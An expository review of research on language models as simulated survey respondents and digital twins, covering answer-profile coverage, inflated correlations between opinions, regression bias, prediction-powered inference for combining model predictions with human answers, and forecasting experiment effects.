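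The abstract of *Beyond the Mean* on the ICML conference website describes the classifier version as the best on nearly every score. In the full paper, however, the classifier's advantage over asking about one claim at a time is clear only for the distribution. The 95% intervals overlap for structure and for individuals. For individuals, they run from 0.33 to 0.42 for the classifier and from 0.25 to 0.35 for the simpler prompt. Even the classifier's correlation of 0.37 corresponds to only about 14% of the variance in discernment.

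The researchers also used the pilot to correct the averages from each prompting method. This helped the worst method most, moving its average rating for false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, compared with a true figure of 2.04. But all four methods ended up between 2.11 and 2.12, including three that had started closer to the truth. The corrected figures were probably little more than the average of the 74 pilot respondents. The correction doesn't change the individual predictions, because it produces only an average for each claim.

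Some of the classifier version's individual fidelity may also come from differences between political groups. Its correlation was 0.37 across all respondents, but 0.29 among independents, 0.22 among liberals and 0.17 among conservatives. The figures for liberals and conservatives are uncertain because those groups were small, but they suggest the model was better at distinguishing liberals from conservatives than at distinguishing one conservative from another.

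## Studies of whole answer profiles and relations between questions

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two towns say whether the council should run more buses and whether it should charge drivers to enter the centre. In both towns, 500 people want more buses and 500 want the charge. In Northtown, the same 500 people want both. In Southtown, half of the people who want more buses also want the charge, and so do half of those who don't want more buses.

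| | Northtown, charge: yes | Northtown, charge: no | Southtown, charge: yes | Southtown, charge: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses: yes | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Buses: no | 0 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

The number of people who support the charge is the same in both towns, which is enough if that is all a council wants to know. But if it plans to introduce both measures together, 500 people support the full package in Northtown and 250 in Southtown. The slope from regressing support for the charge on support for the bus measure also differs. For two yes/no items, the slope is the share of bus supporters who want the charge minus the share of bus opponents who want it, which is 1 − 0 = 1 in Northtown and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in Southtown.

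A silicon sample that matches the distribution of answers to each item could resemble either town, and a score computed one item at a time can't show which. The towns differ in their answer profiles, meaning each respondent's full set of answers. But the distribution of profiles is still a property of the population. Swapping whole profiles between respondents would preserve every combination of answers, so a simulator could reproduce every profile and still assign them to the wrong people.

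### How far each person is from the nearest simulated one

With 100 items, almost no two people give identical answers, so counting combinations of answers doesn't work. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, by Yusuke Kumagae and Masahiro Kaneko, measures distances between profiles instead. On a rating scale, the distance between two answers is their difference divided by the scale's range, so 4 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 are 0.33 apart. On a question with unordered options, the distance is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they differ. The distance between two profiles is the average over the questions both respondents answered.

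For each real person, Kumagae and Kaneko find the nearest simulated respondent. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which focuses on the people the simulation covers worst while ignoring the most extreme cases. Dividing by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours gives the respondent coverage gap:

$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{human} \to \text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human} \to \text{human}}}$$

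If 95% of people have another person within a distance of 0.20 but a simulated respondent only within 0.25, the gap is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. A gap of 1 means that the simulated sample is as close to the real people as a second sample of real people would be. Kumagae and Kaneko used a second human sample as a check and got 1.001 on one survey and 1.000 on the other.

The study drew 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453). It sorted respondents into overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, defined by up to eight facts about them. It used 730 groups from the first survey and 603 from the second, each with at least 100 members. Six models then simulated 100 people for every group. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers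 in the prompt.

For comparison, three statistical methods generated respondents without a language model. The simplest is the baseline of independent draws described earlier, here using each group's real shares. A Gaussian copula keeps those shares and approximates the correlation between answers to each pair of questions. A latent class model assumes that each group contains two types of people with different typical answers.

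| | Coverage gap, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
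| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

All six models covered real people worse than independent draws did, even though independent draws combine answers at random. But the comparison favored the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same groups they were tested on, while the models were given none of those answers. In a second test, they fitted the methods to 100 other people from the same group. The copula's gap was then 1.09 on the values survey and 1.11 on the election survey, still well below every model's. Independent draws also still did better than the models, except for a near tie with Llama on the election survey.

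Given these results, a researcher who already has data from 100 real respondents has good reason to use a copula instead of a language model. The results matter less to someone with no human data, who can't fit a copula. But the models' distance from 1 doesn't depend on any of the three methods.

### Too typical or too strange

The off-support ratio in the table measures distance in the opposite direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one, again relative to distances among real people. Together, the two ratios distinguish a failure to reproduce some real respondents from a failure that produces simulated respondents unlike any real one.

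Llama, Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite had off-support ratios below 1 and coverage gaps above 1. Their simulated people were close to some real people but clustered around typical profiles, leaving unusual people without a counterpart. Kumagae and Kaneko call this pattern contraction. On the values survey, these three models came closer to the median real person than independent draws did, and were farther away only for people who were harder to match.

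On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b had the opposite problem. Some of their simulated people had answer profiles unusually far from any in the human sample. Such a person might report praying daily, not believing in God and considering God very important in life. Each answer is fairly common, but hardly anyone gives all three.

Generating more simulated respondents doesn't readily solve either problem. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, independent draws reached a coverage gap of 1.00 on the values survey, because enough random combinations will include one close to each real respondent's answers. The three models tested at that size had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate by extrapolation that these models would need at least 500,000 simulated respondents per group to reach 1.

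### What improved the profiles

Errors in the answer shares on single questions account for part of the coverage gap. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted each model's answers to match the real shares in every group, the gaps fell to 1.13–1.15 on the values survey and 1.18–1.23 on the election survey. These gaps are slightly smaller than those for independent draws with the same shares, so the models captured something about which answers go together. But their improvement over independent draws was only 7% to 45% of the copula's.

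The gap narrowed for every model on both surveys when the prompt included all of a simulated person's earlier answers instead of up to three. The largest improvements were for Llama on the election survey, from 1.27 to 1.16, and Gemma on the values survey, from 1.20 to 1.11. Changing the temperature made little difference.

More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4 nano's gap on the election survey from 1.39 to 1.25, and most of that drop came from turning reasoning on at all. On the same survey, the gap was 1.26 for the full GPT-5.4 and 1.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on the values survey Gemini Pro did slightly worse than Flash-Lite. No model's gap fell below the copula's at any setting. Reasoning and larger models also made the simulated people more typical, with off-support ratios as low as 0.69.

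### A correlation score that can't detect shuffling

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested relations between questions in an earlier paper, *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They used the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and liberals. They calculated each group's average answer to each question, then correlated these averages across the ten groups for every pair of questions. They then measured how closely the model's correlations matched the human ones.

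One study compared Phi-3, a small language model given persona prompts, with OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts from members of each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the human answers on single questions, but scored only 0.09 on the correlation test, compared with 0.16 for the persona prompts. Two random halves of the human sample scored 0.999.

These low scores reveal a real failure, but a model could also fail and still score high. If Northtown is one of the groups, shuffling its residents' answers about the charge turns it into Southtown, yet half of them still want buses and half still want the charge. The group averages stay the same, so anything calculated from them does too. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that this holds for any shuffle within groups. On their values survey data, independent draws scored 0.994 on this test, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves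 of the human sample.

This is Robinson's distinction between correlations among places and correlations among people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses information and suggest having the model complete whole questionnaires so that researchers can correlate answers across simulated individuals.

### Musical tastes with the right average and the wrong pattern

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, correlated answers across simulated individuals. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 demographic facts about 9,249 Americans from a 2012 survey on the arts and had the models predict which of 17 kinds of music each person liked. They collected 60 sets of predicted tastes per person, or 554,940 in total.

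Cramér's V measures the association between two genres on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly related). Its average across all 136 pairs of genres was similar in the simulated data (0.247) and among people (0.264). But the correlation between the simulated and human values across those pairs was only 0.06, so the models matched the average strength of association while barely reproducing which tastes go together.

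| Pair of genres | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Classical and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Cramér's V doesn't show the direction of an association. The models made white people far more likely to enjoy bluegrass and far less likely to enjoy hip-hop, so the 0.61 in the last row probably means that simulated fans of one genre disliked the other.

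The shares for single genres were also badly wrong, which makes the associations harder to interpret. About 97% of the simulated people liked classic rock, compared with 51% of real people. When nearly everyone likes a genre, that taste can't vary much with any other. Given the simulated shares for blues and classic rock, the association between liking one and liking the other could not have exceeded about 0.3. But this limit leaves most of the fall to 0.04 unexplained.

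Like *Tastes without distinction*, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that correlations between answers had a realistic average strength but the wrong pattern in some models. It tested models on psychological questionnaires, which contain subscales, or sets of items that measure the same trait. In people, items from the same subscale correlate more strongly than items from different ones. In ordinary language models, all the items correlated too strongly. In another class, which the paper calls decision models, correlations were mostly close to the human level, but the answers followed one general direction instead of separating into subscales.

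### Why simulated opinions fit together too neatly

When a researcher asks each question in a separate prompt, only the persona connects a simulated person's answers. Among simulated people with identical personas, answers to different questions are statistically independent, so correlations due to experiences or values missing from the persona disappear. But correlations due to traits the persona includes can be too strong.

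If party is the only thing that connects people's views on two issues, and it correlates at 0.4 with each, the two issues correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A model that exaggerates both correlations with party to 0.7 would produce a correlation of 0.49 between the issues, about three times the real figure.

Bang and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration with three models and three US surveys. Correlations between opinions on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the simulated samples as among people. The most extreme results came from GPT-6.1-Sol, a newer and stronger model than any that Kumagae and Kaneko tested. It answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, so separate prompts can't have caused the excess correlation.

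To fix this, Bang and colleagues added fixed details to each persona, such as how closely the person follows politics and the topics on which they disagree with their party. They drew these details at random, so the details added no information about any real individual. They also adjusted the answers to match human totals for each party. For Qwen on one survey, the correlations between unrelated topics fell to 1.1 times the human level, and the simulated people repeated their answers about as consistently as real people do.

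Training can help too. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses one trained model to estimate how common each answer is and another to estimate which answers occur together. This improved estimates of the relations between questions without making single answers less accurate, although samples of real people were still better.

### Analyses that depend on combined answers

**Segmentation** sorts respondents into types, such as a market researcher's "cautious savers". Jia and colleagues sorted Dutch panel members once by their real answers and once by their digital personas' answers, then compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. On the panel's regular questions, 11 of 12 combinations of model and persona scored between 0 and 0.011, and the best scored 0.133.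 The same personas had brought the distributions of answers to individual questions much closer to the human ones.

This test measures whether the same people are grouped together, so a simulation with realistic segments but the wrong members would also score near 0. The result therefore rules out using these personas to assign people to segments, but doesn't show that the segments were unrealistic. The contraction that Kumagae and Kaneko found is more direct evidence of a problem with the segments, because it could make a small segment of unusual people disappear.

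**Regression** goes wrong when a model's errors are related to the characteristic under study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the formula for a regression on a characteristic $Z$, such as party, when the model's answers contain errors $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{simulated slope} = \text{true slope} + \frac{\text{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(Z)}$$

Opposite errors of 5 points among equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans cancel in the total, but the estimated gap between the parties is off by 10 points.

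The music study contains much larger errors. With other characteristics held constant, white people were 7.5 percentage points more likely than others to like pop, but in the models' answers they were about 17 points less likely. Women were 11 points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, but the models put the gap at 56 points. Bisbee and colleagues found similar reversals in political regressions, even though their simulated averages were fairly close to the real ones.

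Measures of polarization often count how many people take the same side on issue after issue. Everyone in Northtown gives the same answer on buses as on the charge, but only half of Southtown does. A simulation that links opinions too tightly would make Southtown look more like Northtown. In GPT-6.1-Sol's simulation, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times the real one, and opinions within each party varied only 41% as much as among real people. Correcting the totals for each question doesn't solve this. After such a correction on one of Bang and colleagues' surveys, unrelated opinions were still 1.5 to 2.4 times as correlated as among real people.

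In agent-based simulations, simulated people influence one another over many rounds, so their initial combinations of opinions affect who meets whom. Suppose people talk only to those who share their view on buses. In Northtown, everyone they talk to also agrees with them about the charge, but in Southtown only half do. The same rule of persuasion could leave Northtown divided and bring Southtown to a consensus.

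Simulated people can also react too strongly to messages. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which news stories slightly changed people's support for government spending. The average effect on the topic of the story was 0.10 standard deviations among people and 0.64 for Qwen with demographic personas. With the improved personas, it was still between 0.39 and 0.48, so if simulated people with these personas repeatedly read the news, their opinions would probably change far too fast.

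## Using model predictions alongside human answers

A researcher who doesn't trust a silicon sample to replace a survey can still use one to make a small survey more precise. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It can give valid population estimates even when the model is badly biased, but the number of interviews it saves depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals' answers.

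### Correcting a model with a small survey

Suppose a city has background records on 11,000 residents and wants to know their average support for public transport spending, on a scale from 0 to 100. It can afford to ask 1,000 of them, chosen at random.

1. A language model predicts an answer for all 11,000 residents from their records.
2. The city asks the 1,000. Their real answers average 58, but the model's predictions for the same people average 66, so the model is 8 points too high.
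3. The predictions for the other 10,000 residents average 67. Subtracting the 8-point error gives an estimate of 59.

The survey alone would have given 58. The estimate is one point higher because the model's average prediction is one point higher for the residents who weren't surveyed than for those who were. If the model had been 30 points too high for everyone, the estimate would still be 59, because a shared bias cancels. If it had predicted the same answer for everyone, the two averages would be equal and the estimate would be 58.

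The correction therefore removes shared bias but can't create information about individuals. The differences the model predicts between people may also be mostly wrong, so a tuned version of the method gives them less weight:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{others}} - \bar{f}_{\text{asked}})$$

$\bar{y}$ is the average human answer, and the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the average predictions for people who were not surveyed and for those who answered. The predictions get full weight when $\lambda = 1$ and none when $\lambda = 0$. The researcher uses data from the people who answered to choose the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise.

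A regression could also supply the predictions, but it needs earlier answers to the same question. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) points out that many survey questions are new or reworded, and that a language model can make predictions for them without such data. It adds that the method works only if the results still get their validity from human answers. The people surveyed must also represent the same population as the people whose answers are only predicted, because the correction assumes that the model makes similar errors for both groups.

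### How many interviews the predictions can replace

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give a formula for the best possible gain. With the best $\lambda$, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of people's answers, $n$ is the number of people asked, $N$ is the number of other people with predictions only, and $\rho$ is the correlation across people between predictions and answers. Without a model, the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. When $N$ is very large, the term in brackets is close to $1 - \rho^2$, so the researcher needs only that fraction of the original interviews.

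| Correlation across people | Interviews that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 |
| 0.2 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 360 |

With a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues measured for digital twins, the predictions save 40 interviews out of 1,000. That saving doesn't account for the time needed to collect the twins' records, about two and a half hours per person. The gain is smaller still when there are fewer predictions. If researchers interview 1,000 people and have predictions for only 1,000 others, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 32%, instead of the 64% they would get with a very large pool of predictions.

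The formula doesn't include the model's average or the spread of its predictions. Variance compression is harmless here because $\lambda$ rescales the predictions, but a poor choice of $\lambda$ can increase the estimate's variance. If predictions vary 63% as much as human answers and correlate with them at 0.2, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.32. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would raise the variance by about 14% compared with using the human answers alone.

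*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a different measure, the amount of human data that an ordinary statistical method would need to predict as well as the model. By a similar measure, Peng and colleagues' twins predicted about as well as a statistical method trained on 180 participants. Such a method may itself predict individuals poorly, so the result doesn't mean that a survey could do without 180 people.

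In 2025, Broska, Howes and van Loon extended the approach to experiments, calling it "mixed-subjects design". According to Wang and colleagues, the design uses human answers as the standard and model predictions as potentially informative observations, and it helps researchers choose the mix of the two in advance.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, work through a budget of $5,000, with human answers at $5 each and predictions at one cent. The money buys 1,000 human participants, or 970 participants and two predictions each for 7,500 other people. The mixed design is as precise as a purely human study with about 1,900 participants.

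However, this example uses artificial data in which the predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.64 to 0.77. At a correlation of 0.2, giving up 30 participants to pay for the predictions would reduce the variance by about 1% at most.

### Dividing a fixed number of human answers

Researchers can also train the model on human answers, so they have to decide how many to use for training and how many for correction. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model's errors on people it trained on don't reliably indicate its errors on everyone else.

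Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, using a US diet survey with 8,500 participants and two questions from Pew's panel. They tried four ways of prompting or training models. Without correction, the estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average. A tuned correction based on 100 human answers reduced the average error to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

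Most of that improvement came from the human answers. The average weight on the predictions was 0.15 for the diet survey and 0.3 and 0.05 for the two Pew questions, so the corrected estimates were close to a plain average of the 100 answers. The predictions added as much precision as one to seven extra respondents on average, and 14 in the best case. With the weight fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than the human answers alone, as if 32 to 43 of the 100 people had not replied.

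Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers from the diet survey between training and correction. The error was smallest when 200 went to training and 800 to correction. Using 800 for training gave the largest average gain in precision, but there was more bias and the gain was much less certain. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, unless the researcher mainly wants a model for follow-up questions.

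A single correction for the whole population can also make estimates for one group less accurate. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Krsteski and colleagues list simulating individuals as a harder problem that correction doesn't solve.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) examines how to divide human answers among the questions in a survey. A model might distinguish people well on whether they would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte but give nearly everyone the same answer on banning gas stoves. The gas-stove question then needs more human answers.

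Suppose the answers to two questions vary equally, but the correlation between model predictions and human answers is 0.8 for the first question and 0.2 for the second. If different people answer each question, the best split of 1,000 interviews is about 380 for the first and 620 for the second. Raw accuracy is a bad guide to this split, and nobody knows the correlations before the survey.

### A test of whether twins save any interviews

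Wang and colleagues call a set of twins statistically substitutable for part of a human sample if a smaller sample plus the twins' predictions gives a valid estimate at least as precise as the full sample would. The answer can differ for every quantity and every study design. They ran four tests:

- **Aggregate fidelity:** whether the twins reproduce the average human result.
- **Individual signal:** whether predictions track who answers above or below average.
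- **Recovery of missing interviews:** whether that signal is strong enough, when estimated from a limited sample, to make up for people nobody asked.
- **Stability across populations:** whether a correction learned from one set of people works for another.

They reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each comparing two versions of a question, and used the twins' existing predictions from GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows six of the experiments. Effects are in standard deviations, and the correlation is calculated across people who saw the same version.

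| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Base rate | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.03 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

In the framing experiment, which described the same choice as a gain or a loss, the twins came fairly close to the human effect, but their answers contained no useful information about individuals. The twins had their highest correlation in the proportion dominance experiment, which compared a percentage of lives saved with a number of lives, but their average effect was slightly in the wrong direction. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

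To measure how far predictions could reduce the number of participants needed, Wang and colleagues imagined a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. For predictions to make up the missing 10%, $\rho^2$ has to exceed 0.1, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.32. None of the twins reached that. In 500 random trials for each experiment, at the studies' real sizes, the predictions never made up the shortfall. Even with unlimited predictions, the best twins could have reduced the required sample only to 93.3% of its original size.

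Smaller studies did not do usefully better. With 114 of 128 planned participants, the trials for proportion dominance succeeded 17.8% of the time, but probably by chance. A correlation estimated from 114 people will sometimes pass the threshold even when the true correlation is 0.26.

Judgement experiments are a hard test for twins, so the researchers added a study in which party should matter a lot. In it, 1,056 American partisans rated how warmly they felt towards each party and how human they considered its members. They also guessed how the other side would answer. Each party overestimated the other's hostility, by 24 to 38 points depending on the measure. Six models predicted these ratings.

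| Model | Average error in the overestimates, in points | Average correlation | Variance reduction, weight known | Variance reduction, weight estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.22 | 6.0% | −7.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.19 | 4.1% | −1.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15.8 | 0.19 | 6.9% | −17.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.0 | 0.20 | 5.6% | −13.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.11 | 2.2% | −308.1% |
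| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.02 | 0.4% | −18.9% |

GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.8 were about equally good at distinguishing individuals, although one model's error on the averages was nearly three times the other's. The fourth column shows the saving if the researcher knew the right $\lambda$, and the last column shows the saving when they had to estimate $\lambda$ from 115 people. Negative figures mean that the predictions made the final estimate less precise.

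The losses in the last column are so large partly because Wang and colleagues applied the correction to different people, the Twin-2K-500 participants. Any error in $\lambda$ is multiplied by the difference between the two samples' average predictions, which is close to zero within one population but can be large between populations. The figures are therefore a stronger reason to avoid reusing old corrections than to avoid the method within a single survey.

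Combining model predictions with human answers was much more effective at correcting the averages than at reducing the number of interviews needed. With 500 human answers, the average distance between Llama 3.1 8B's estimates and the human results fell from 75.5 points to 6.6, even though its predictions contained almost no information about individuals. These results cover only the original 1,056 people. Nobody had asked the Twin-2K-500 participants the same questions, so the accuracy of the corrected estimates for them is unknown.

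Richer personas didn't reliably help either. Before correction, a written summary of each person gave GPT-5.4 its best estimates and Qwen3.8 its worst.

### Predicting the results of experiments

An experiment's average effect is also a population figure, and in some ways it is easier to predict than an opinion share. Suppose 50% of people support a policy, and 55% do after reading a message in its favour. If a model predicts 60% and 65%, both figures are wrong but the 5-point effect is right. Shuffling the simulated answers among people in the same experimental group wouldn't change the predicted effect. A model can therefore predict the effect correctly without predicting any particular person's answer correctly, as long as its average error is the same with and without the message.

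Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested GPT-4 on 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had the model simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each version of an experiment, then compared the average simulated responses between versions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

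GPT-4's training data could have included reports of some of the experiments, but the correlation remained high for those that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff. The correlation was lower in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, though pooled expert forecasts did no better there.

The predicted effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. A correlation can't show this error, which would matter to someone planning an experiment. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expected an effect twice as large as the real one would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

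*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models as survey respondents, gives similar advice. It describes a model as good enough for finding the likely direction of an effect in a pilot, but recommends a statistical baseline for deciding how many people to recruit.

A model that predicts well on average can also fail in the next experiment. In the framing and sunk cost experiments above, the same twins got one effect roughly right and predicted the other in the wrong direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of human results while others distorted their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that resembling people on earlier tasks, however closely, can't ensure valid conclusions on a new one. It is safer to have a model rank several messages and then test the best few on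 people, because the human test will expose a bad prediction.

Individual effects are much harder to estimate. The rise from 50% to 55% could mean that 5 people in 100 switched to yes and nobody else changed their answer, or that 30 switched to yes and 25 switched to no. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the experiment, because they observe each person's answer either with the message or without it, but not both. They therefore can't check a model's predictions about whose answers a message will change person by person.

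Researchers can use human answers to check whether effects differ between groups, which models predict less reliably than main effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

### When the prediction is about one person

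In a survey of thousands, wrong predictions can cancel out, or the researcher can correct the average prediction, but neither fixes the prediction for an individual respondent.

Filling in missing answers is probably the mildest use of model predictions. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), three models predicted people's unseen answers from about 20%, 50% or 80% of their known ones. The models generally did better than two baselines that used only the similarity between questions, and they gained more from additional answers. The remaining errors may be tolerable if an analyst needs the completed file only for population totals, and the analyst can measure them by comparing predictions with the answers of people who did respond.

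Filling in missing answers with predictions raises more concerns when an employer or a clinic acts on them. When Park and colleagues reran their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, the best ones matched 72.8% of people's survey answers. If errors were independent, a record with ten filled-in answers would have about a 4% chance of being completely correct (0.728 to the tenth power). By the same calculation, only about 10% of people would give the same ten answers themselves two weeks later. People who are asked again can explain a change of mind, but they may never learn that a program answered for them. Some people also leave a question blank because they don't want anyone to know the answer.

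**Targeting messages** requires only a rough ranking of people. Suppose a campaign wants to reach the tenth of the public most worried about online tracking, and its predictions correlate with people's actual worry at 0.2. If both follow a bell curve, about 17% of the people it selects will belong to that tenth, compared with 10% if it picked at random. That improvement may be worth having for cheap advertisements. But about five out of six people selected will be misclassified, which matters much more if the classification affects the prices they pay or whether someone investigates them.

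Finding the people a message would persuade is harder still, because worried people aren't necessarily persuadable. Choosing one message for everyone requires predicting only average effects, which models do better, so some harmful uses are easier than individual targeting. Bickley notes that Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most effective ones.

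Using a model to speak for someone requires the most accuracy, since the person may have no chance to object. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported that digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they model. The errors can be very one-sided. On the Twin-2K-500 vaccine question, about 45% of people refused, but only 4% of twins did. Even if every twin that refused belonged to a person who refused, the twins would have accepted the vaccine for about 41 of every 45 people who refused it.
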